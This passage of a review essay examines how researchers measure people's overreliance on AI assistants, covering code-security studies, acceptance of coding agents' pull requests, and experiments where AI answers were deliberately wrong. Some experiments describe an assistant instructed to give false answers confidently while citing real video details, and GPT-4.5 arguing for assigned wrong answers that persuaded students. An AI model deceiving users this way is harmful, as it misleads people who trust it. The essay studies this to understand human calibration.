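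Some of the case descriptions give more detail about how people used the assistant. One participant asked for a function that opens a file, then added an instruction not to open anything outside the permitted folder. The assistant returned code that only checked whether the file path began with the folder's name, and the participant accepted it. Another participant received signing code that lacked an import statement, worked out from the error message what was missing, and wrote tests before submitting it. The tests checked whether the code worked but not whether it was secure. Both participants put some thought into their answers, but little of it would show up as edits to the assistant's code.

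### Confidence and trust in the same study

After the tasks, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved each one correctly and securely. Those with the assistant also rated how strongly they agreed that they had trusted it to produce secure code. On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident that their code was secure than those without it, even though they often wrote less secure code.

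Among people who wrote insecure code for the encryption task, those with the assistant rated their belief that the code was secure at 3.5 on average on a five-point scale, while those without it averaged 2.0. Perry and colleagues report a difference in this direction on every task. But on the database task, only one person without the assistant wrote insecure code, so that comparison relies on a single person's rating for the group without the assistant.

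They also found that people with secure answers had trusted the assistant less than people with insecure ones. On a five-point scale, the average trust ratings were 1.0 for secure answers and 3.44 for insecure ones on the signing task, and 1.3 and 3.9 on the folder task. These gaps are large, but only one of the 33 people (3%) gave a secure answer on the signing task, so the 1.0 is one person's rating. The 1.3 is the average of three people's ratings.

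Even with more people, we couldn't tell whether distrust led them to write secure code. A person who knows about symbolic links can see that the assistant's code is faulty, and would distrust it for that reason. People might also have lowered their trust rating after the task, since the survey came at the end.

Perry and colleagues treat copying as a sign of trust, but some participants' remarks show why the two should be measured separately. One participant wasn't sure what kind of key the encryption needed and planned to test the code later, but said "I'll trust my AI for now". Another was weak in JavaScript and trusted the machine to know more. Comparing their answers with the AI's output could give the same result for both, even though the first participant relied on the AI while still in doubt.

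Perry and colleagues had the data to test whether people who kept more of the assistant's code were more confident in it. They compared edit distance with security, and confidence with security, but not edit distance with confidence. Their paper therefore suggests that having an assistant made people more confident in insecure code, but not that copying the assistant's code did.

### Professionals with a newer assistant

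Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied a similar question with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. The simpler task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, a standard way of granting access without sharing a password.

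Copilot helped developers finish the OAuth task. With it, 20 of 22 produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But none of the working or nearly working programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though all the developers knew that the researchers would assess security.

Most of the developers thought they had solved the tasks securely, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 14 of 22 thought so with Copilot and 17 of 22 without it. On the OAuth task, 17 of 22 thought so with Copilot and 14 of 22 without it. The total across both tasks was 31 of 44 in each condition, and Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

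This result doesn't refute Perry and colleagues, whose study used different tasks, a weaker model and mostly students. With 22 people per group on each task, the newer study could also have missed a modest effect. But this result shows that people can be badly overconfident about security without any AI to copy from, and it weakens the case that assistants reliably add to that overconfidence. Because every program was insecure, the study can't show whether people were more confident in secure code than in insecure code.

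These developers may not have been thinking about security. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised it in their prompts, and five more mentioned it only by repeating the task's wording. *From Preventive to Reactive*, a study of 15 professional engineers, concluded that assistants produce plausible but incomplete security unless users direct them otherwise.

One of the two who did raise it had received code from Copilot that accepted any server's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate the server. The developer asked Copilot to double-check the security, and it replaced the faulty part. Edit distance can also mislead here, because someone who pastes the corrected version has caught a serious error but has an edit distance of 0 from the closest output. When the researchers later added a similar request to the end of other participants' chats, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of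 outdated or unspecified encryption standards. It did much worse on OAuth, where it neither corrected nor mentioned several common faults.

### How much consultants kept

Researchers have also used this idea to study business writing. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants realistic tasks, some that generative AI could do well and others that looked similar but were beyond it. According to MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?*, AI improved performance by as much as 40% on the tasks it could do well, but lowered it by an average of 19 percentage points on the others.

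The researchers used "retainment" to mean how much of the AI's output people copied into their work. In *Jagged Frontier*, ericabelson summarises the results: high retainment often went with better work on tasks that AI could do, but meant submitting wrong answers on tasks beyond it. Knowing that a consultant kept 90% of a draft is therefore not enough to judge whether that was a sensible decision. We also need to know whether the draft was any good.

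### Accepting code from agents

Many programmers now use coding agents instead of pasting AI answers. An agent edits files and runs commands itself, and its work enters a project unless somebody objects. Programmers often package these changes as a pull request, a proposal that someone has to approve, or "merge", before it becomes part of the project. Researchers can then count how many of an agent's pull requests people merge unchanged.

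Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's Claude Code in early 2025. Projects accepted 83.8% of them and merged 54.9% of the accepted ones without revision. For comparison, the researchers examined 567 pull requests that the same developers had made in the same projects without the agent. Projects accepted 91.0% of these and merged 58.5% of the accepted ones without revision. Since it is normal to leave a colleague's work unchanged, merging AI-assisted code without revision isn't by itself a sign of relying too much on AI.

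When people revised the agent's pull requests, nearly half of the revisions included bug fixes, so the reviewers were evidently reading some of the code. It is unknown whether they read the rest carefully, because careful and careless approvals leave the same record. These figures also exclude any changes developers made before opening the pull request.

The share of accepted agent pull requests merged unchanged varies between studies. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports an average of 74.1% across two groups of developers. A project's core developers modified 28.3% of the agent pull requests they accepted, and peripheral developers modified 23.5%. The core developers may have been more careful, had higher standards, or used agents for harder work.

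A merge is also often less of an independent check than it sounds. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, the person running the agent also merged its work in 81% of merged cases for OpenAI's Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. In these cases, a merge shows little more than that the user accepted the work.

Records of whole working sessions show more of what happens before the code is final. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They compared the code that agents wrote with the code that developers committed, or saved to the project's permanent record. They found that 59.4% of the agents' code survived. Agents overwrote about 8% themselves, typically after the user had asked for something different. Users deleted about 30% and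 rewrote only about 3% by hand.

So these developers controlled the code mainly by discarding it or asking for another attempt, and rarely edited it. If we looked only at the code they kept, we'd see so few edits that they'd seem to accept almost everything. In the logs, users also objected to the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts, which suggests they weren't accepting it blindly.

These survival rates aren't very stable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports a rate of 44% for the first release of the same dataset, which had about 6,000 sessions. The rise to 59.4% might come from better agents, different users or changes in the data, and we can't determine which from the two averages.

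A larger share of the agent's code survives when people leave the coding to it. In vibe coding sessions, where the agent wrote over 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both human and agent contributed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's output may have been better suited to the task in vibe coding, or users may have examined it less.

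They also ran a program that scans code for possible security flaws. It flagged 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 committed lines in vibe coding, 0.15 in mixed sessions and 0.12 when humans wrote all the code. We wouldn't expect more flaws if the extra code had survived because it was better, so this favours the less flattering explanation. But people may use vibe coding for work where flaws matter less. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) was happy to let an agent "just run wild" when building prototypes.

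Tracking how long code lasts in a project doesn't show any more clearly whether people were right to accept it. Rahman and colleagues, whose structural measure is described above, tracked 854,139 lines in 215 projects and tested how their conclusions changed with the method. When they treated each line as independent evidence, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that people modified code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, they found this in only three analyses, no more than after randomly shuffling the labels for who wrote the code.

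### Approving code without being sure of it

These records don't show what developers thought of the code they accepted. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 people who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Half also said they sometimes accepted code they only partly understood because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code they didn't fully understand or no longer saw as their own.

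The survey relied on developers' own accounts and didn't ask how likely any particular piece of code was to be correct. Still, the answers suggest that developers have doubts about a good deal of the code they accept. Treating every unedited approval as a sign of confidence would overstate how sure these developers were.

Users can have practical reasons to approve code despite such doubts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers said they had only a surface understanding of code they hadn't written, which made it slower to review. Each time they asked the agent for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. A user who finds a small fault may therefore have to choose between living with it and starting the review over. A user who accepts the code at that point does so more to avoid the work of checking than out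 of confidence in the code.

Agents can also do harm that comparing code would not reveal. They run commands and read files, and a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the finished program. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, which was not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. Wu and colleagues note that approving actions this way can be reasonable when they are familiar or low-risk, so these percentages aren't rates of overreliance either.

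To find out whether people examined code that they left unchanged, researchers need to observe them reading it, for example with eye tracking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking on reviewers of code labelled as AI-written and found that they gave it the same scrutiny but spent more time on it. Edit distance would not measure this extra reading time.

### What a small distance can establish

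When someone submits a long answer that is nearly identical to one of the AI's outputs, we can be fairly sure they copied it. If the output was wrong and they left the error in, they relied too much on the AI. Edit distance can pick out likely copies from thousands of answers, and experts can then judge whether the copied text was wrong.

A large distance between the user's answer and the AI's output is much harder to interpret. The user may have corrected the AI, ignored it, or kept its mistaken idea and changed the wording. Only the last is overreliance. On short answers, even a small distance may be a coincidence, since there are few ways to write one line of code.

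The distance also doesn't measure confidence. Suppose two people paste the same faulty function unchanged. One is 95% sure that it works, and the other is 40% sure but has a deadline in ten minutes. Both relied on a wrong answer, and the distance is 0 in both cases, but only the first person is likely to be surprised when the function fails.

To learn whether confidence follows the accuracy of copied answers, researchers would need to record how far each answer is from the closest AI output, whether that output is correct, and how confident the user is. They would also need enough right and wrong copied answers to compare, which are hard to get when the AI is nearly always wrong, as in the security studies, or nearly always right. Planting errors is one way to get more wrong answers when the AI is nearly always right.

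## When the AI is wrong, do its users become less sure?

In several experiments from 2026, users were only slightly less confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right. In some of these experiments, just having an AI to ask made people more confident. People resisted wrong answers best on questions where they already held a firm opinion, but even then the AI often changed their minds.

### Why researchers plant errors

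AI systems make more mistakes on hard questions, and people also tend to feel less sure on those questions. If users are less confident when an AI makes a natural mistake, they may only be reacting to the difficulty of the question. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors. They choose at random whether the assistant gives a right or wrong answer, so the questions are equally hard on average in both cases.

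Planting errors in the AI's answers also lets researchers separate the effect of having an AI from the effect of getting good answers. A good AI makes people more accurate, which gives them a reason to be more confident. If bad answers raise their confidence just as much, better accuracy can't explain the increase.

The errors in the experiments below are somewhat artificial. In most of them, the assistant stated its errors without any hesitation that might have warned users, and it was wrong far more often than a good model of late 2026 would be. The results show how people react to a wrong answer, but not how often they would get one.

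### Puzzles with a chatbot that is often wrong

In their first study, Shaw and Nave set up the GPT-4o chatbot to give wrong answers to about half of the puzzles. People who had access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People without the chatbot solved 45.8%.

After the last puzzle, everyone rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. People with the chatbot averaged 77.0, and people without it averaged 65.3. But the chatbot also improved the average score. If half of its answers were wrong, people who had it solved about 51.3% of the puzzles, which gives these figures for overconfidence:

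- Without the chatbot: 65.3 − 45.8 = 19.5 points
- With the chatbot: 77.0 − 51.3 = 25.7 points

Accuracy rose by 5.5 points, enough to justify almost half of the 11.7-point rise in confidence. The rest of that rise increased overconfidence from about 20 points to about 26.

A single overall confidence rating can't show whether people were less sure of the answers they got wrong. But chance decided how many wrong answers each person's chatbot gave, so Shaw and Nave could check whether people who received more of them ended up less confident. Confidence fell by only 1.1 points for each extra wrong answer, which could easily be chance. A person's expected score fell by about 5.6 points when the chatbot gave a wrong answer instead of a right one on one of the seven puzzles. Even the largest drop in confidence that is plausible given the data, 2.9 points, is only about half the drop in score.

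The third study provides more direct evidence because its 450 participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. Each person also did one puzzle without the chatbot, for comparison.

| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 77.5 | 52.7% | 25 points |
| Chatbot had the right answer | about 82 | 74.4% | 8 points |
| Chatbot had a wrong answer | about 82 | 37.7% | 44 points |

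Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference in people's confidence between puzzles where the chatbot gave a right answer and puzzles where it gave a wrong one, although accuracy differed by 37 points. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, overconfidence with the chatbot was about 26 points, barely higher than without it, but accuracy varied much more from puzzle to puzzle.

This comparison may understate users' doubt. It includes every puzzle where a chatbot was available, even though people in the first two studies didn't open the chat on nearly half of the puzzles. It also combines people who followed a wrong answer with people who rejected it and then solved the puzzle, and the second group had good reason to be confident.

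The planted errors were the tempting wrong answers to the puzzles, so the chatbot may often have confirmed a wrong answer that people already had in mind. A more unusual error might have raised more doubt.

Answers given with more confidence were somewhat more likely to be right. A rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right, which would turn a 50% chance into about 55%. But this calculation adjusts for whether the chatbot was right, so it doesn't show that people could tell when it was wrong. Good puzzle-solvers may simply have been more confident in general.

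### Pay, feedback and a time limit

In the same study, 238 of the 450 people earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% among everyone else. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't become suspicious of everything.

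When people worked on puzzles with the chatbot available, pay and feedback raised their accuracy from 49.6% to 63.3%. Their confidence didn't rise and may have fallen slightly, so their overconfidence shrank considerably.

It is less clear whether pay and feedback protected people from the chatbot's errors in particular, because they also raised accuracy without the chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Relative to these baselines, a wrong answer in the chat lowered accuracy by about 12 points without pay and feedback and 19 points with them. These estimates are imprecise because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, but they don't suggest that pay and feedback reduced the harm. People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were working harder on every puzzle. It is also unclear whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both.

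The second study, with 485 people, tested time pressure. A limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. The limit did not make people noticeably more willing to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted under the limit and 74.6% without it.

Right answers especially helped people in a hurry. Under the time limit, those who opened the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles the chatbot got right, but only 12.1% of those it got wrong. Everyone in this study had the chatbot and gave a single confidence rating at the end, so the study can't show whether hurried people were less sure of their wrong answers.

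### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. To measure the two, they looked at the puzzles on which people had consulted the AI and its answer was wrong. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected it and solved the puzzle, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, they rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

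The data don't fully support the label "surrender". Shaw and Nave recorded which answers people gave, but not how carefully they had considered the chatbot's answers. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation twice and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, as does someone who worked out the same wrong answer alone and opened the chat to check it.

Shaw and Nave's main measure of surrender is how much more accurate people were when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The gap was very large, with odds of success about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right. But this measure has a similar problem, because people would show such a gap with any adviser they listened to, including one they had good reason to trust. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender isn't always irrational.

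Other researchers have applied the term more widely. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a paper on how students use generative AI for maths, describes its findings as "the behavioral signature of that surrender operating at population scale".

In the first study, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong AI answer they had consulted. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds. In the second study, trust again predicted following the chatbot, but the reasoning test didn't.

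People filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have increased the trust they reported, even if trust also led them to follow it. These results also don't show who was most confident in their wrong answers.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had no option to abstain. Someone who doubts every available answer may prefer not to answer, and researchers can observe that choice without asking for a confidence rating. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on abstention with 3,132 people in total.

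All participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model from StepFun.

The researchers chose details that people rarely describe in writing, so that the model would invent answers without being told to give wrong ones. In the first experiment people asked the live model, and in the others they received one of three replies that the researchers had recorded for each question. For the uniform, which is white and red, the recorded replies were blue, yellow, and white with dark blue trim.

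| Experiment | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| 1b | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2, money at stake | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3, no money at stake | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3, money at stake | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4, no money at stake | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
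| 4, money at stake | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

With the AI available, people nearly stopped abstaining. They also gave fewer correct answers, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The effect was much the same in the fourth experiment, where the AI's reply appeared automatically, so it doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

Only the second experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, people without the AI reported an average confidence of 29.6, close to the 27.6% of questions they got right. People with the AI reported an average of 75.9 but got 10.0% right, so they were overconfident by about 66 points.

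These averages include abstentions, because Marcoccia and colleagues asked for a rating after every question. A person who writes "I don't know" and then moves the slider to 0 lowers the average, and far more people abstained without the AI. But abstentions can explain only a small part of the difference. Even if everyone who abstained without the AI gave a rating of 0, the average for actual answers in that group would be about 36. The average with the AI would still be about 76, so at least 40 of the 46 points would remain.

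Without the AI, people abstained much less in this experiment than in the others. The researchers suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

Money had less effect on confidence than the AI did. In the groups with money at stake, people gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. With money at stake, confidence rose from 29.6 to 37.7 among people without the AI but hardly changed among people with the AI, going from 75.9 to 73.5. Accuracy with the AI rose from 10.0% to 17.3%, perhaps because people asked it about fewer of the six questions, an average of 4.93 instead of 5.44.

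Under these rules, answering pays off only if you're more than 50% likely to be right. People with the AI were about 74% confident on average, so answering made sense given their confidence. But they lost about 6 cents per question, while people without the AI lost about 1 cent. This loss doesn't mean they were reckless, since a careful person who was that confident would also have answered.

In the third and fourth experiments, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question. Abstention with the AI available rose to between 7% and 8%, still far below the level without it. The researchers had expected money to increase abstention less when people had the AI, but found no significant sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

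At least one of the AI's replies was correct by the study's own answer key. The key accepts "green", one of the three recorded replies about a turtle in the film *Momo*. It also accepts "white" for the football uniform. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6%, or 11% with credit for the white uniform. People with the AI and no money at stake scored about the same, between 7% and 11%.

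Newer models do much better on these questions. In July 2026 the researchers tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on them. All three failed the question about which car a character drives in an Italian comedy, but about 13 of their 18 replies were acceptable by the study's answer key. A person who copied from one of these models would probably have outscored the people who had no AI. The 66 points of overconfidence therefore depend heavily on the researchers' choice of questions and model, and we shouldn't expect a similar figure in everyday use.

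The experiments also had no group whose AI was usually right. They show that people with a bad AI were much more confident than people with no AI, but not whether a good AI would have made them even more confident.

### An assistant that turns wrong

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) compared a helpful assistant with a deceptive one. Each of the 917 participants answered nine questions in three rounds, about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the Titan submersible. Everyone could watch short videos that contained the answers. Some participants could also ask an assistant running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos.

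For one group, the assistant was helpful in all three rounds. For another, it was helpful in the first two rounds, when over 90% of its answers were correct, but gave false answers in the third, when only about 8% to 10% were correct. The researchers had instructed it to sound certain and to mention real details from the videos.

Accuracy depended heavily on whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. These are the approximate results for the longer videos, which lasted from one to five minutes:

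| | Correct, had watched the relevant part | Correct, had not watched it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceiving AI | 81% | 17% |

For the short videos, people who had the deceiving AI and hadn't watched the relevant part were also right about 20% of the time. About 45% of answers for short videos and 60% for long ones fell into this group.

Yet average confidence stayed near 4.5 on a five-point scale. People who hadn't watched the relevant part were slightly less confident, but confidence was almost the same whether they had a helpful AI, a deceptive one or none. We can't calculate how overconfident they were from a five-point scale, but if their confidence had followed accuracy, it would have been far lower at 17% correct than at 85%.

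The high confidence ratings can't all be due to the AI. People who had no AI and hadn't watched the relevant part of a long video got only half their answers right, yet they were nearly as confident as everyone else. Many participants may have settled on a high rating and kept using it. But a separate analysis found that having an AI, whether helpful or deceiving, offset some of the drop in confidence on longer videos.

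Participants chose whether to watch, so those who watched may have been more careful in other ways, and watching might not have helped the others as much. But the deceiving assistant was assigned at random, and the difference between 85% and 17% is too large to be explained by who chose to watch.

Some people reacted to the false answers, even though average confidence didn't show it. With short videos, people asked the AI and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers when they had the deceiving assistant, compared with 7.9% when they had the helpful one in the same round. For long videos, the figures were 13.8% and 9.9%. With short videos, people who had the deceiving assistant also took slightly longer than people with no AI, perhaps because they were checking its answers. People who grew suspicious could go back to the video and finish with a correct answer they were confident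 in, which would keep the average rating high.

Møller and colleagues point out that the deceiving assistant had also earned people's trust in the first two rounds. People might have been more doubtful of an assistant that made mistakes from the start.

### Does a record of mistakes make people doubt?

Shaw and Nave found that people with an AI were more confident than people without one, as did Marcoccia and colleagues. Møller and colleagues didn't find this overall, perhaps because confidence was already near the top of their scale. Of the studies described so far, only those by Shaw and Nave and by Møller and colleagues compared right AI answers with wrong ones, and neither found that people were less confident when the AI was wrong.

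All three studies also used questions most participants knew little about, or puzzles on which people tend to make the same mistake as the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is an independent test with a wider range of questions. It addresses two gaps in the earlier studies by measuring what people believed before they used the AI and by giving some of them feedback without pay, though it doesn't directly replicate any of the three.

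Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

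In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. Whether the AI was right hardly affected how often it persuaded students on this question. In the first experiment, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, a difference that could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 during the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

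Jones and colleagues treat 0 on their scale as a pure guess between the two options, so a rating of 21 means about a 60% chance of being right, and 76 means an 88% chance. On that reading, overconfidence rose from about 10 points to about 41. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked a question with an unusually low first rating.

Students did better on questions where they had been sure of their answer, and those who knew something about a question could evidently spot some bad arguments. But in the first conversation of these two experiments, when the assistant disagreed with an answer students had been sure of, it persuaded 84% of them when it was right and still persuaded 57% when it was wrong.

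In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was always one that the student had answered correctly and with high confidence. The assistant always gave the wrong answer, with an argument for half of the students and without one for the other half. The students did become less sure, with average confidence falling from 95 to 81, but their accuracy fell from 100% to 71%. As the researchers interpret the confidence scale, the students' stated chance of being right dropped by only 7 points, while their accuracy dropped by 29.

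An assistant's past mistakes made people more doubtful only when they found out about them. In the second experiment, nobody learned which answers were correct. In the fifth conversation, 89% of students accepted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 90% accepted the answer of one that had always been right. The students still rated the first assistant as wrong more often, at 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the second.

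In the third experiment, students were randomly assigned either to learn the correct answer after each conversation or to get no feedback. With feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% of students to abandon their last answer if it had always been right before, but only 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. These students weren't paid for correct answers, so feedback can work without payment. Shaw and Nave couldn't show this because their treatment combined the two.

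However, the same feedback made students more vulnerable to a reliable assistant's first mistake. Those who had seen it answer correctly four times were the most likely to give up a correct answer when it was wrong.

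## Can people judge how well they did with an AI's help?

People tend to overestimate their scores when they use an AI with no errors planted by researchers. But in the best comparison available, people working alone overestimated theirs by just as much. AI users were also slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Because no errors were planted, that difference may only reflect how hard the questions were.

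Most of this evidence comes from Fernandes and colleagues, who released a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2025 as "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser".

### Twenty law school problems with GPT-4o

In Study 1, 246 people in the United States worked through 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, with a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o beside each problem. They had to send at least one prompt per problem. A button let them copy the problem and its options to paste into the chat.

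The AI users got 12.98 problems right on average. In the earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people without AI averaged 9.45 on the same problems. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Users therefore did much better than unaided people but slightly worse than the AI they consulted.

After working through 20 problems without feedback, users believed on average that they had got 16.5 right, which was 3.5 too many. Nobody in the study scored above 16. Users had predicted a score of 16.0 before the test, so their estimates became slightly less accurate.

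Asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. This group scored 13.0 but estimated their score at 16.8. Another 31 people, who described the AI as a partner with remarks such as "we did this", scored 13.1 but estimated 18.2. Their error was larger than the heavy users', but Fernandes and colleagues saw no clear effect of how people used the AI.

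According to Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question. In Study 1, people sent 11,944 prompts, an average of about 2.4 per person per problem, so some must have sent many more than one. About three-quarters of the prompts were copies of the problem's text.

On the confidence slider, users averaged 82.5 out of 100 for their right answers and 77.0 for their wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 that random ratings would give. For 36 of the 246 users, confidence did no better than chance.

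### People without AI overestimate too

Study 1 had no unaided group of its own, so it can't show how much of the overestimation came from using AI. For Study 2, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people to work with the AI and 250 to work without it, and promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. These are the results from both studies:

| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, no AI |
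|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 246 | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimated score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In Study 2, the AI raised the average score by 3.6 points and people's average estimate of their own score by 3.5. People using the AI knew roughly how much it helped. People with and without the AI were still far too optimistic about their scores, and they were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

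The comparison between the two groups isn't perfect. The AI group was 6.7 points short of a perfect score and the other group was 10.3 points short, so AI users had less room to overestimate, and their overestimate took up a larger share of it. The researchers also excluded 43 of the unaided people but only five of the AI users, mostly for finishing too quickly, which could skew the comparison if people who rush judge themselves differently.

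Still, this is weak evidence for the claim in the press release's title that AI use *makes* us overestimate our performance. Fernandes and colleagues report that bias was twice as large with AI in Study 1, but they were comparing their participants with Jansen and colleagues' older sample. They also note that overestimation in Study 2 was slightly larger without AI.

### Misjudging oneself or misjudging the AI

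Users in Study 1 also overestimated the AI. They guessed that it would have scored 17.7 on its own, about 4.1 more than it did. (The spread of the answers implies that a few people entered impossible numbers above 20. But in the two groups of scorers where the spread was normal, the averages were 17.7 and 18.0, so the guess really was high.)

Someone who copies most of an AI's answers and thinks it gets 17.7 right should expect to score about the same. Users estimated their own score at 1.2 points below their estimate of the AI's, and they actually scored 0.7 points below the AI. If they had known the AI's real score and still placed themselves 1.2 points below it, they would have estimated about 12.4, close to the 13.0 they got. On these averages, overestimating the AI is enough to explain all of users' overestimate of their own scores.

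This explanation doesn't cover people who worked without AI, yet they made an error of the same size. It would be something of a coincidence if two unrelated errors came to 3.8 and 3.9 points. Perhaps the problems mislead people in both cases. Their wrong options are meant to be tempting, and a bad argument for one may be about as convincing from ChatGPT as it is when people think of it themselves.

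Researchers could check whether the users who thought most highly of the AI also overestimated themselves most. Fernandes and colleagues don't report this, but their data are public. Even a strong link wouldn't show that a high opinion of the AI caused the overestimation, because people may have judged the AI by how well they thought they had done.

The explanation matters for newer models. GPT-4o got 68% of these problems right, and a model from late 2026 would probably get nearly all of them right. Someone who copied the newer model's answers and still estimated 17 out of 20 would be underestimating their score.

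### Does the Dunning–Kruger effect disappear?

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which low scorers overestimate themselves most, disappears when people use AI. They base this on a statistical model in which each person has a level of skill, and two further numbers describe how a group judges itself:

- Expected score = 20 × Φ(skill)
- Expected estimate = 20 × Φ((skill + bias) ÷ noise)

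Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Bias moves everyone's estimate up or down. Noise above 1 pulls all estimates towards the middle of the scale, as if people knew little about their own skill. That raises the estimates of low scorers and lowers those of high scorers. Fernandes and colleagues count a result as a Dunning–Kruger effect only if bias is positive and noise is above 1.

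In Study 1, estimated noise was 1.78 for the earlier unaided sample and 1.01 for AI users. In Study 2, it was 1.53 without AI and 1.13 with it. Suppose one person's skill should earn them 6 out of 20 and another's should earn them 14. With the Study 2 values for unaided people, the model predicts that they will estimate their scores at about 11.2 and 16, so the weaker person overestimates by 5.2 points and the stronger by 2. With the values for AI users, the predicted estimates are 10.7 and 16.9, which are 4.7 and 2.9 points too high.

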